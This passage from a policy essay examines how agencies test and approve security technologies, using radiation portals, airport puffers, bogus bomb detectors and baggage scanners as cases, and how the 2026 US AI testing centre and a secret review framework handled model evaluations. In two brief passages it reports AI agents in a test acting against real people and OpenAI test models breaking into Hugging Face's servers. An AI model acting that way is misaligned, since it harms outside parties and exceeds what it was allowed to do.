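According to the Congressional Research Service, the team not only noted the lack of an independent operational test but also found that the results were poorly tied to operations. DNDO had not measured the smallest amount of material the ASP could detect, so a better score on the test objects did not readily translate into a better chance of catching smuggled uranium. The team judged the data insufficient to assess the ASP in primary inspection. It was more hopeful about secondary inspection, because the performance of handheld detectors varied widely with the officer's judgement and fatigue. Thompson said the ASP could substantially reduce that variation if it worked in the field as intended.

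Both sides could find support in the report. In its comments, the department disputed most of the technical findings but accepted the one about bias. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Lieberman Says Independent Report on DNDO Confirms Earlier Findings*, the committee's chairman, Joe Lieberman, took the same report as support for the GAO. A Secretary who had read only the sentence about bias might have thought the report vindicated the tests.

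### The argument for a separate tester

The review team wrote that a developing agency should not be the testing authority because of its "inherent conflict of interest", and recommended an independent organisation for operational tests. John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wanted no money spent on installing the machines until valid tests showed they worked significantly better than the existing ones. James Langevin, chairman of the subcommittee that heard Thompson, warned that without independent testing the government could deploy ineffective equipment, according to Physics Today's *New radiation detectors for US ports leave lawmakers skeptical* (2008).

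Langevin also complained that the GAO's report and the review team's were both "extremely nuanced" and didn't make clear whether the ASP was achieving its goals. The reviewers were hardly to blame, since they could explain why the data were weak but couldn't supply measurements that DNDO had not taken. A separate tester with its own budget could have taken them, and that is probably a better reason to have one than the risk of cheating.

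The 2008 tests are a partial counterexample. DNDO still had no independent testing organisation when it planned them, yet the GAO found the results credible within their limits. Scrutiny by auditors, scientists and Congress had apparently improved the test design even though DNDO stayed in charge. But that scrutiny came after two years of disputes, and few programmes receive so much. It would be sensible for the developer to run developmental tests and for someone else to run the operational test.

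### CAISI in 2026

CAISI did not build the models it tested or want to buy them, so it did not have DNDO's conflict of interest. But its independence was still in doubt because of the officials who oversaw it.

In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought the White House removed him because of the administration's feud with that company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal story. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

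In June, administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out that month's executive order. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, so officials could still use its findings, but outside researchers could no longer check them. In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the centre as no longer publishing its research.

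The same story reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that the centre might alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry.

The centre also has little money. It gets about $10 million a year from Congress, and Transformer put its total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times that funding and more than three times the staff. A small budget can weaken both a tester's work and its independence, since a centre that can't afford enough computing power or staff has to rely more on developers' help. OpenAI has urged the government to give CAISI more money and responsibility. It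 may be right, but a company's support for the body that tests its products is weak evidence that the body is strict.

The administration describes its AI policy as a "whole-of-government effort". A White House spokeswoman said that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. A short halt to publication is defensible, because reports on models that can carry out cyber-attacks might reveal details useful to attackers, and security agencies may be better at spotting them. But the White House announced in early August that the review framework was complete, and three months later the centre was apparently still not publishing. As the halt continues, the order's implementation becomes a less convincing explanation for it.

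Some people also argue that closeness to the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. CAISI would benefit from both. An independent tester is also of little use if nobody consults it, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision about Fable 5.

Britain's experience suggests that a tester can be close to the head of government and still publish its results. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director. Yet its reports on Mythos Preview and Astra give success rates, the state of the safeguards and faults in its own simulations. AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. Publishing the reports let OpenAI respond to specific points, such as the missing filters.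 Readers must still trust AISI about any tests it left out.

Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings privately. Outsiders can't tell which as long as CAISI publishes nothing.

An informal reporting line is harder to defend than a formal one because it may leave no record of which findings the White House saw first or asked to change. If CAISI works closely with the president's staff, it could at least log their comments and its replies, as the Independent Review Team did. It could also publish a list of every evaluation it completes, including those whose results stay secret, because an agency that chooses which reports to release can give a false impression of its findings overall, even if each published report is accurate.

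The same questions apply to private testers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. Each company would presumably choose and pay its own auditor, so the auditor would have some reason to avoid findings that would lose it the contract. An official who receives such an audit should ask whether the company could stop the auditor from publishing, and whether the company has dismissed an earlier auditor.

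### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The June order also called for a voluntary framework that sets out how developers submit models for review. The White House finished it around 1 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the text, participants, terms, criteria for early access and legal authority, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold. It argues that Congress can't properly oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that a company excluded from it can't find out why. The complaint also quotes an unnamed White House official, who said that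 things being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

By mid-September the White House's science office had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. He learned the names of two officials involved but almost nothing about the framework.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies and withheld every record it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of the 30 records, which total 60 pages. The framework and a draft executive order are seven pages each, and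 the other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model.

Some of the grounds for withholding these records are stronger than others. The government said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which is an ordinary commercial reason for withholding them, and hackers might also want such a list. Governments routinely protect legal advice like that in the draft order.

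Withholding the framework is harder to justify. The government claimed the exemption for national security, which covers properly classified information, although the White House official had seemed to say in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The government also claimed that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. This is surprising because, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November. A judge can check such claims by reading the withheld records in private.

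### What attackers could use

There are good reasons to keep some findings secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The government publishes crash-test results for cars, but nobody can use those results to make a car less safe, whereas an attacker might be able to use a published jailbreak the same day.

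An official can sort a test report by what an attacker could do with each part:

| Part of the report | Use to an attacker | What the agency could publish |
|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak or unrepaired software flaw | Immediate | Its existence and seriousness, with details after the repair |
| How much metal hides uranium from a portal | High for as long as the portal is in service | Whether the portal met the standard |
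| Test tasks and answers | Some, and developers could train on them | The subjects, the number of tasks and a few retired examples |
| Success rates and numbers of runs | Usually little | The figures, unless they reveal a serious weakness |
| Who paid for, ran and edited the test | None | Everything |

Deciding whether to publish success rates is difficult. If the government announced that its portals missed half of all hidden uranium, a smuggler might take the risk. Keeping the figure secret could deter some smugglers for a time, but it would remove public pressure to improve the portals.

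The Independent Review Team's report shows how secrecy meant for sensitive details can also cover embarrassing ones. The department marked all 178 pages "For Official Use Only". Congressman Bart Stupak asked for a public version and said he could see no gain from hiding the report except to avoid embarrassment. Some of the technical appendices may well have deserved protection. But it would not have helped a smuggler to learn that DNDO had a conflict of interest or that nobody had run an independent operational test.

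### Checking a secret result

In the ASP dispute, secrecy did not prevent outside checks. Congress received the full review, and Thompson publicly described its conclusions in general terms. GAO auditors read the classified guidance on shielding, and the National Academies published an abbreviated version of their 2009 report. Hickok complains that the 2026 order gives the GAO no role and requires no unclassified summary for Congress.

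A reviewer with a security clearance needs the raw data, enough time and the right to disagree in public. The agency can remove secret details from the reviewer's report but should not be able to change the conclusion. If the agency chooses the reviewer and can also veto the findings, the review is effectively the agency's own.

The agency can then write a public summary, which the reviewer checks against the full results. A statement that a model "performed acceptably" is almost useless. The agency could instead write that the model completed the attack in 6 of 20 runs with its safeguards off, and that nobody tested the filters. The public would then know how much evidence there was without learning how to carry out the attack.

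Delaying publication works well for flaws that someone can fix. Security researchers often give a software company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. The agency should set the publication date before it sees the results, because an official who can postpone publication indefinitely can suppress the report.

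Delaying publication is less useful when no repair is possible. A developer can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and a port may keep using a portal with a known blind spot for years. The agency may then have to keep the details secret for as long as the model or portal is in use. During that time, any outside check depends on a reviewer with a security clearance, preferably one the agency did not appoint.

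## What approving too early and too late has cost

An official who has checked a test's design, its numbers and who ran it may still have to decide on weak evidence. Approving too early can put a faulty machine into service, and approving too late leaves people without the protection a good machine would have given. Security screening has two clear examples of approving too early and one possible example of approving too late.

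### The puffers

In June 2004 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, began trying out explosives trace portals. The machines, which travellers called "puffers", blew puffs of air at a passenger standing in a booth to shake particles from their body and clothing, then analysed the particles for explosives. That August, suicide bombers destroyed two Russian airliners, and TSA wanted a quick way to find bombs that metal detectors miss.

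GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) reports that TSA tested machines from General Electric and Smiths Detection in laboratories and at a few airports during 2004, and tested modified versions until May 2005. The results suggested that the machines were unreliable. TSA tested the machines against only some of its 157 requirements, and its officials could not tell the auditors which ones. The manufacturers had also supplied the airports with different configurations from those in the laboratory, and needed more than six months to recreate the ones that had passed. During those months, TSA decided to give General Electric a contract without competition.

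TSA started sending Smiths machines to airports in July 2005 and General Electric ones in January 2006, without an operational test of either final model. It bought 207 and, by the auditors' count, deployed 101 to 36 airports before it stopped in June 2006. Dirt and humidity caused some of the problems. The specification called for at least 1,460 hours between critical failures, but the General Electric machines averaged 559. They were still available 98.05% of the time, and the requirement was 98.38%, so an official who saw only the availability figure would have thought they had nearly passed.

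TSA had tried puffers at several airports for several months without noticing the problem, and one official blamed a lack of data. A modest trial would probably have revealed the problem. Ten portals running 16 hours a day would run for a total of 4,800 hours in 30 days. In that time, ten portals that met the specification would break down about three times in total, while ten as unreliable as General Electric's would break down eight or nine times, a difference that would seldom arise by chance.

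Blogger Paul (2009), writing on TSA's official blog, put the total cost at about $29.6 million, including $6.2 million for maintenance. He gave a slightly lower peak of 94 machines at 37 airports, which works out at about $315,000 for each machine that reached a checkpoint. TSA decided in 2008 to phase out the machines.

TSA officials said they had hurried because of the threat from suicide bombers. The threat was real, and $30 million is little compared with the loss of an airliner, but the first machines arrived almost a year after the Russian bombings, which left time for a month's trial. TSA also used the puffers only for secondary screening, on passengers whom officers could have patted down instead, and it could not say whether even a working puffer was better than the existing procedures.

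### The GT200 and the ADE 651

The GT200 was a plastic handle with a swivelling aerial that supposedly pointed towards explosives or drugs. Iraqi forces used a similar British product, the ADE 651, at checkpoints. The Associated Press reported in February 2010 that Thai agencies had bought more than 700 GT200s since 2004, at about $30,000 each. A month earlier, the British government had warned other countries that the GT200 was wholly ineffective, according to Thai PBS World's *GT200*.

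Thailand's science ministry then tested the GT200 in 20 trials. In each trial, testers put explosives in one of four boxes and an operator used the device to find the right one. Reuters' *Thailand* (2010) reported an announcement by the prime minister, Abhisit Vejjajiva, that the operators had succeeded four times. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2010) pointed out that guessing would succeed 25% of the time, or in five out of 20 trials.

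A column in Prachatai describes the test as double-blind, meaning neither the operator nor anyone nearby knew where the explosives were. Blinding is essential for a device with a loose aerial, because a small, unconscious hand movement can make the aerial swing. The column compares the GT200 to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.

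Twenty trials were enough to test the GT200 because it was supposed to be so good. If it found explosives 90% of the time, it would have had less than one chance in a trillion of scoring four or fewer. The test could not rule out that the device was slightly better than guessing, since a true success rate of up to about 40% was still plausible, but its sellers claimed much higher accuracy.

Abhisit stopped further purchases but did not ban the device. Security forces kept using it, especially in the south, where they were fighting an insurgency, and some soldiers worried that relying on it put them in danger, according to the Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out*.

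The device had seemed to work, and the security forces credited it with many finds in the south. But an aerial that swings at random will sometimes point at a bomb, especially if soldiers use it where they already suspect one. In October 2009 the GT200 missed bombs that injured dozens of people in two southern provinces. Isra News' *Is GT200 a bogus bomb detector like ADE-651?* reports that the security forces explained one of these misses by saying the bombers had taken their motorcycle away and brought it back after the search. That may have been true, but without a controlled test nobody could tell whether such explanations were valid.

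Porntip Rojanasunan, who headed the justice ministry's forensic institute, told Isra News that the device was "better than nothing". But a detector that signals at random can be worse than nothing, because a soldier who gets no signal may wave through a car he would otherwise have searched.

The GT200's false alarms also did harm. Human Rights Watch said the authorities had used the device to detain large numbers of alleged insurgents, and called for an end to such arrests. In an article published by the Cross Cultural Foundation (2010), a Thai measurement scientist recalled that these arrests had led a member of a human rights subcommittee to ask him about the device two or three years earlier. The member couldn't explain how it worked, so the scientist couldn't give an opinion. They would have learned more from a blind test with a few boxes than from an explanation of the physics.

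British courts convicted the sellers of both devices of fraud in 2013. A Thai court dismissed a case against one supplier for lack of evidence that its executives knew the devices were faulty, according to The Nation's *Court dismisses fraud case over bogus GT200 bomb detectors*. In 2021 and 2022, more than a decade after the blind test, the Thai army had 757 of its GT200s tested again. The Nation's *NSTDA explains its THB7.57m test fee for bogus GT-200 bomb detectors* (2022) puts the fee at 10,000 baht per device. That is about 1% of what Thailand had paid for each one, so a test before the first purchase would have cost little by comparison.

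### Baggage scanners after Lockerbie

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had a candidate machine for finding such bombs in checked baggage. It used thermal neutron analysis, which bombards a suitcase with neutrons and detects the gamma rays given off by nitrogen, an element in most explosives. In July 1989 the FAA proposed requiring airlines to install these machines, which weighed ten tons and cost $1 million each (McGuire, 1989, *Explosive Detection Producing Explosive Controversy*).

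Researchers soon warned that the machines would raise many false alarms and probably miss a bomb as small as the one at Lockerbie, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA's New Bomb Detector Flawed, Researchers Say* (1989). A presidential commission agreed in May 1990. GAO's *Aviation Security* (1994) adds that the commission criticised the FAA for basing its specifications on staff estimates. The FAA had not tested pressurised aircraft to find out how small a bomb could destroy one. Its plan would have cost about $897 million over five years.

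Congress responded with the *Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990*, which barred the FAA from making airlines buy or use explosives detectors until the agency's head certified that the equipment could find the kinds and amounts of explosive likely to destroy an airliner. The certification had to be based on tests that followed protocols the FAA had developed with outside scientists, and the equipment had to work "under realistic air carrier operating conditions". The Act gave the FAA 18 months to finish the tests and set a goal of having new equipment in place within three years, by November 1993.

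The Act restricted only compulsory use. The FAA could still buy and install uncertified machines itself, and for the first 18 months it could order airlines to use them if it found they would significantly improve security.

The FAA published its standard in September 1993, two months before equipment was supposed to be in place. By December it had tested seven devices in the laboratory, and none fully met the standard. The first to pass, in December 1994, was the InVision CTX-5000, which scans a suitcase much as a hospital scanner scans a patient. In Deseret News' *Explosives tracker certified* (1994), an FAA official explained the delay by saying "It's all physics," meaning that it is hard to find a very small amount of explosive without many false alarms.

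Airports had to wait even longer. Aviation Week's *FAA Certifies Detector* reports that the FAA planned a two-year operational evaluation. Congress ordered baggage scanners deployed only after a White House commission recommended it in 1996, and the first CTX-5000 under that programme entered service in January 1997, according to the National Academies. The government paid for the machines under a contract for at least 54, worth at least $52 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA buys advanced explosives detectors*. In 2001 airports were still using the scanners far below their capacity.

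| Period | Length | What mainly held up deployment |
|---|---|---|
| November 1990 to September 1993 | 34 months | The FAA was writing the standard, and the technology was not ready |
| September 1993 to December 1994 | 15 months | No machine met the standard |
| December 1994 to January 1997 | 25 months | Airport trials, cost and the lack of an order to deploy |
| January 1997 to September 2001 | 56 months | Installation costs and underused machines |

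The standard therefore accounts for at most the first 49 of these 130 months, and probably fewer, because a looser rule would not have made the CTX-5000 ready sooner. It might have put weaker machines into airports, as some foreign governments did and the FAA's own scientific advisers recommended. FAA officials replied that such equipment had recently performed worse than expected in tests at a foreign airport. Some of the FAA's technical staff thought the agency had lost 18 months to two years by not focusing enough on combining different kinds of detector.

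The airlines had financial reasons to resist. They expected to pay from $250,000 to more than $1 million per device, and possibly more than $2 million for a combination of devices at one location. In 1992 the FAA approved eight systems for airlines to try on electrical items in carry-on bags, but only one airline volunteered. FAA officials blamed the price, although the auditors pointed to the systems' shortcomings.

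The airlines also had reason to distrust the FAA, because it had tried to impose the neutron machines on them without rigorous testing. That haste therefore contributed to the later delay. Airlines and auditors wanted airport tests before certification, but the FAA relied on its laboratory, partly because airport tests would have added about six months. It tested at airports anyway, after certification.

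Without the Act, airlines might have spent most of a billion dollars on machines that would probably have missed another Lockerbie bomb. The stronger case that approval came too late concerns the years after 1994, when a certified scanner existed but few airports had one. As far as anyone knows, no bomb in checked baggage destroyed a US airliner between Lockerbie and 11 September 2001, and scanners for checked bags would not have stopped that day's hijackers. The delay may therefore have caused no deaths, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1995.

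### Who notices and who pays

Machines approved too early can end up in a warehouse, where auditors can count them. The Washington Times (2012) reported that a congressman was still asking "Where are the puffers?" six years after TSA stopped deploying them. Late approval usually leaves nothing to count. A delay seems prudent if no attack happens, but after an attack it may seem inexcusable, even if nobody can show that the machine would have found the bomb. This may explain why the FAA pressed for neutron machines after Lockerbie and TSA rushed to deploy puffers after the Russian bombings.

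A mistaken early approval can also go unnoticed for years, as happened with the GT200 bomb detector, because a detector that never works looks much like a good one when bombs are rare.

The official who decides is seldom the one most harmed by approving too early or too late. Taxpayers paid for the puffers. In Thailand, soldiers, bystanders and people under arrest bore the risk of a device that others had chosen, and the detainees were in a poor position to demand a test. Passengers bore the risk of delaying baggage scanners, while airlines stood to pay for the machines. The airlines had experts and a trade association to argue their side, whereas the passengers on some future flight did not yet know they would be on it.

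Three well-known cases can't show which error is more common. Auditors and journalists look into failures, so an early approval that worked well may never get a report of its own. Long delays are also hard to interpret. HSToday describes a later GAO review in which one screening system took almost four years to finish operational testing, another took more than seven, and a third never finished. But all three had failed TSA tests, so the delay may have kept bad machines out of airports.

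Estimating how often agencies approve devices too early or too late would require a list of every device an agency considered over, say, 20 years, with its decision on each and a later measure of how well the device worked. But agencies have little reason to keep testing devices they refused.

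## Deciding while the result is still disputed

An official faced with a disputed test result can approve the technology, approve it in a limited form, delay the decision for a retest, or refuse approval. The official has three questions to answer before choosing.

The first question is what kind of dispute it is. A retest can make up for a poor design or too few runs, but it can't settle what counts as passing or how much risk to accept. An official who skips this question may spend a year on new measurements that the two sides interpret as differently as the old ones.

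The official should then ask whether settling the dispute could change the decision. In February 2010, Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano gave up on using the ASP for primary inspection. The National Research Council found faults in DNDO's analysis that made it hard to tell how much the ASP differed from the existing system. The council still agreed with her, because correcting the faults would not have reversed her conclusion unless the department also changed its criteria, for example by giving more weight to shielded uranium.

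The next consideration is what people lose while the official waits. They lose little if a new detector would replace one that already works, but much more if nothing else does the job.

If settling the dispute can't change the decision, the official should decide at once. If it can, and delay would do little harm, a retest is usually best. Limited approval suits cases where delay would do serious harm and the agency can contain a trial. Refusal is right when the risk would remain too high even after the best retest the agency could afford. Refusal and delay both keep the technology out of use, but a delay should come with a date and a test that could end it.

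### How much a flawed pass is worth

Suppose that before a test, an official estimates a 10% chance that a technology is unsafe. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 100 would be unsafe and 900 safe. If the developers have rehearsed with the test materials, perhaps 80% of the unsafe ones and 95% of the safe ones pass, which is 80 unsafe and 855 safe technologies. About 8.6% of those that pass are therefore unsafe, so a pass should barely lower the official's estimate of the risk.

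A rigorous test might pass 10% of unsafe technologies and 90% of safe ones. If 100 of 1,000 technologies are unsafe, 820 would pass, and 10 of those, or about 1.2%, would be unsafe.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule. If *p* is the initial chance that the technology is unsafe, *u* the share of unsafe technologies that pass and *s* the share of safe ones that pass, the risk after a pass is *pu* / (*pu* + (1 − *p*)*s*). A pass lowers the risk substantially only if *u* is much smaller than *s*. If every technology passes, the risk stays at 10%.

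| Test | Unsafe ones that pass | Safe ones that pass | Risk after a pass | Risk after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed | 80% | 95% | 8.6% | 31% |
| Rigorous | 10% | 90% | 1.2% | 50% |

A failure on the rehearsed test still matters, since it triples the probability that the technology is unsafe. Half of the technologies that fail the rigorous test are safe, so regulators who refuse approval have good reason to state what would reverse their decision.

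The dispute is often about whether a flaw mattered, as with the ASP rehearsals. Suppose the official thinks the test is equally likely to have been as weak as the rehearsed one or as strong as the rigorous one. The pass rates then average 45% for unsafe technologies and 92.5% for safe ones, and a pass lowers the risk to about 5.1%. A disputed pass is therefore some evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than an undisputed pass on a rigorous test.

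### What a retest is worth

Whether 5.1% or 8.6% is low enough depends on what the official stands to gain and lose. Suppose approving a safe product gains 80 units, approving an unsafe one loses 1,000, and refusing gives 0. If the product has a 10% chance of being unsafe, immediate approval yields an average of 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −28 units, so refusal is better.

The official could also order a rigorous retest, which costs 6 units, and approve the product only if it passes. There is an 81% chance that the product is safe and passes, and a 1% chance that it is unsafe and passes. The retest is therefore worth 0.81 × 80 − 0.01 × 1,000 − 6 = 48.8 units.

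With these gains and losses, approval beats refusal only if the risk is below about 7.4% (80 ÷ 1,080). A pass on the rehearsed test leaves the risk at 8.6%, which is too high for approval. The disputed pass would be enough to justify approval, although a rigorous retest would be better still.

A retest is worth paying for only if it catches enough unsafe products. If it passes 90% of safe products, as before, but catches fewer than about 41% of unsafe ones, the official would do better to refuse approval without retesting. The rehearsed test catches only 20%, so an agency that ran it again at the same price and approved the product on a pass would lose 17.6 units on average.

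The best choice also changes with the other assumptions. Each row below alters one of them, and refusal is always worth 0.

| Change | Approve now | Rigorous retest first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −28 | 48.8 | Retest |
| The chance that the product is unsafe is 1% | 69.2 | 64.3 | Approve now |
| The chance that the product is unsafe is 50% | −460 | −20 | Refuse |
| An unsafe product loses 100 units | 62 | 57.8 | Approve now |
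| The retest catches 30% of unsafe products | −28 | −11.2 | Refuse |
| The retest takes up half the product's useful life | −28 | 16.4 | Retest |

With the original gains and losses, the retest is the best choice if the initial risk is between about 1.5% and 38%. Below that range the product is probably safe enough already, and above it too many unsafe products would pass the retest.

The last row matters most for products that soon become outdated. If a newer version will replace a product within a year, a nine-month retest is worth almost nothing, because a safe product would have only three months of use left. The Congressional Research Service put an ASP's normal life at about ten years. For a product that lasts that long, a nine-month delay lowers the retest's value only from 48.8 units to about 44.

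Invented units can make guesses look precise. The National Research Council criticised DNDO's draft cost-benefit analysis for giving three significant figures to qualitative values. DNDO had also tested its break-even result against only one unknown, the probability that the portals would encounter a smuggled weapon. An official should rely on a calculation like this one only if the best choice stays the same across all the values that informed critics consider plausible. If the best choice changes, the official can still use the calculation to identify which number to argue about.

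### Who should bear the doubt

Some disputes will still be open when the decision is due, and a rule then has to say whether doubt counts for or against the developer. The argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer has four premises:

1. The developer knows most about the product. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies to AI a point from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* case, which New Zealand brought against France. He argued that the party causing a threat may hold most of the information about it.
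2. Much of the harm from an unsafe product falls on other people, and some of it may be irreversible. A wrong approval can therefore cost far more than a right one gains.
3. A company works harder to produce evidence if it can't sell without it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have this motive and AI companies lack it, because rich technology firms simply budget for fines.
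4. A government can check evidence more easily than it can produce it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) wants developers to demonstrate safety, but adds that governments will have to build the capacity to evaluate their claims.

The first premise is weaker for AI than for portals, because a developer may know more about its model than anyone else and still not know enough. Companies can present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Carpenter (2024) gives deep uncertainty about AI's harms as one reason a simple version of drug-style approval would fit AI badly. This uncertainty limits what an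 official can learn from the developer's evidence, but it is hardly a reason to move the burden of proof to the public, who know even less.

One objection is that delay harms people too. In the example, nine out of ten products that an official refused without a retest would have been safe, and even the rigorous test stops one safe product in ten. The burden should therefore be lighter when delay would do great harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also describes a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty justifies restrictions but does not require them, so officials can weigh the harm of waiting.

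Critics also fear that demands for evidence will never end, since someone can always think of another test. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that the US government evaluated AI models that were withheld from the market and then re-released, and that nobody knew what would make them safe enough. The best reply is to set the criteria for retesting in advance.

The 2008 ASP tests show how this can work. According to the GAO, a machine could not start or finish a test phase with any critical or severe faults, more than 10 faults that needed a workaround, or more than 15 cosmetic ones. DNDO proposed a rating for each fault, but CBP, whose officers would use the machines, made the final decision. These rules contributed to one company's machine finishing a phase about four months late, but the company knew what it had to fix. CBP also added a requirement that the machine run for 40 hours without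 new problems. This check was sensible, but developers complain about criteria that grow in this way.

Fixed criteria should bind the developer as well. If a company can submit the same unsafe product to the rigorous test three times and failures are ignored, the product's chance of passing at least once rises from 10% to 27%. The agency should limit the number of attempts, require a real change to the product between them, and count the failures. The criteria should also bind officials. In 2008, department officials said the Secretary could rely on preliminary test reports if the results favoured the ASP. Using preliminary results only when they are favourable, and otherwise waiting for the final report, biases the decision towards approval.

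A deadline stops the agency from postponing its decision indefinitely, but the rule must also set out what happens if the agency misses it. If the product then goes ahead automatically, an understaffed agency will approve products it has not checked. If the product stays blocked, the agency has little reason to hurry. A reasonable compromise is to start the deadline period only when the developer has delivered all the agreed evidence, and to let the product go ahead if the agency is late, except where the possible harm is irreversible.

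The remaining objection is that established companies gain an advantage. A retest that costs 6 units is a minor expense for a company that expects to earn 80, but it would stop a newcomer that expects to earn 5. Governments can reduce this problem by exempting products that pose little danger and by paying for small companies' tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests that developers might compete to make better safety cases, which could also ease the regulatory burden on companies that build on their models. That would help a start-up that builds on someone else's model, but not one that wants to train a rival model, so the objection still partly holds.

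### Why waiting for the ASP was cheap

The department could wait for the ASP because PVT monitors were already screening cargo. In 2010 testimony, the GAO said DNDO had shifted its focus from closing gaps elsewhere to replacing equipment at established ports. Delay therefore postponed an upgrade at places that already had protection, and the gaps elsewhere would have remained even if every ASP had arrived on time.

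The main drawback of waiting was more false alarms. But each ASP was expected to cost $65,000 to $100,000 a year to operate and maintain, compared with about $12,000 for a PVT monitor, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both machines also used helium-3, a scarce gas, to detect neutrons. DNDO planned to recover the gas from each PVT monitor that an ASP replaced. If there still wasn't enough, the department would have had to choose between installing ASPs and extending the older system.

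Waiting also gave a cheaper alternative time to emerge. The National Research Council had suggested better software for handheld detectors, so DNDO gave Sandia National Laboratories the handheld readings from the 2008 tests. Sandia's software, which the department already owned, greatly improved the results. In some cases the handhelds appeared to outperform the ASPs, although most of those differences were within the margin of error. Over ten years, a PVT monitor and a handheld would cost about $640,000, compared with more than $1.2 million for an ASP and a handheld.

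The improved handheld was not yet finished. Someone had to run the software by hand, and an officer still had to find the right spot on the container. DNDO nevertheless dismissed handhelds in its draft cost-benefit analysis without comparing them properly. The GAO reports that when Napolitano cancelled the ASP in October 2011, she told Congress that CBP would keep its existing portals and use next-generation handhelds in secondary inspection.

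Waiting would have been harder to defend at a crossing with no monitor, where even a mediocre ASP might have been better than nothing. But the department could have installed a PVT monitor there for about half the ten-year cost of an ASP.

### Deploying a few machines and learning

In its 2009 interim report, the National Research Council advised the department to install its unused ASPs at various sites, for both primary and secondary inspection. Staff would learn how the machines performed in different places, engineers would improve them, and the department would avoid a large initial purchase. The council advised against buying more until the department had addressed the report's findings and the ASP had proved preferable in a cost-benefit analysis.

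Running a few machines at working ports can reveal faults that don't appear at a test site. In earlier testing, one company's ASP took longer to sound the alarm for a particular isotope than the two seconds allowed after a vehicle left the portal. The workaround was to hold every vehicle until the machine had cleared it, and only a trial at a port could show how much that would delay traffic. CBP officials expected to find new problems during the first few years of use even if the tests went well. The GAO warned that faults could be more expensive to correct in the field, especially if DNDO went straight from certification to full deployment, as the law allowed.

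The department replied that it would begin with a small number of "low impact locations", as it had with the PVT monitors. That limits the damage from a fault, but testing at a quiet crossing reveals little about how well the machine will work at Los Angeles. The National Research Council's advice to use various sites was better in this respect, provided the busy ones kept their old monitors running beside the new machines.

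A trial is also of little use if nobody can act on the results. The ASP suited gradual improvement because engineers could upgrade its software without changing the detectors. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had a tool that reanalysed recorded data, so software upgrades could be assessed without new physical tests. But the companies had not made their software interchangeable, although the specification required it. One company's program couldn't reproduce its own results from the standard data file.

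Congress told DNDO in 2009 to follow the advice on using the spare machines. More than a year later, the department still had not decided whether to, because it wanted to complete operational testing and certification first. DNDO also preferred to buy ASPs in large numbers, for uniform performance and economies of scale, but a large order has those advantages only if the machine works. The ASP then failed three rounds of CBP's field validation trials at working ports. After the cancellation, DNDO collected data from five ASPs at truck weigh stations in five states, too late to inform a large purchase.

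### When limited approval fails

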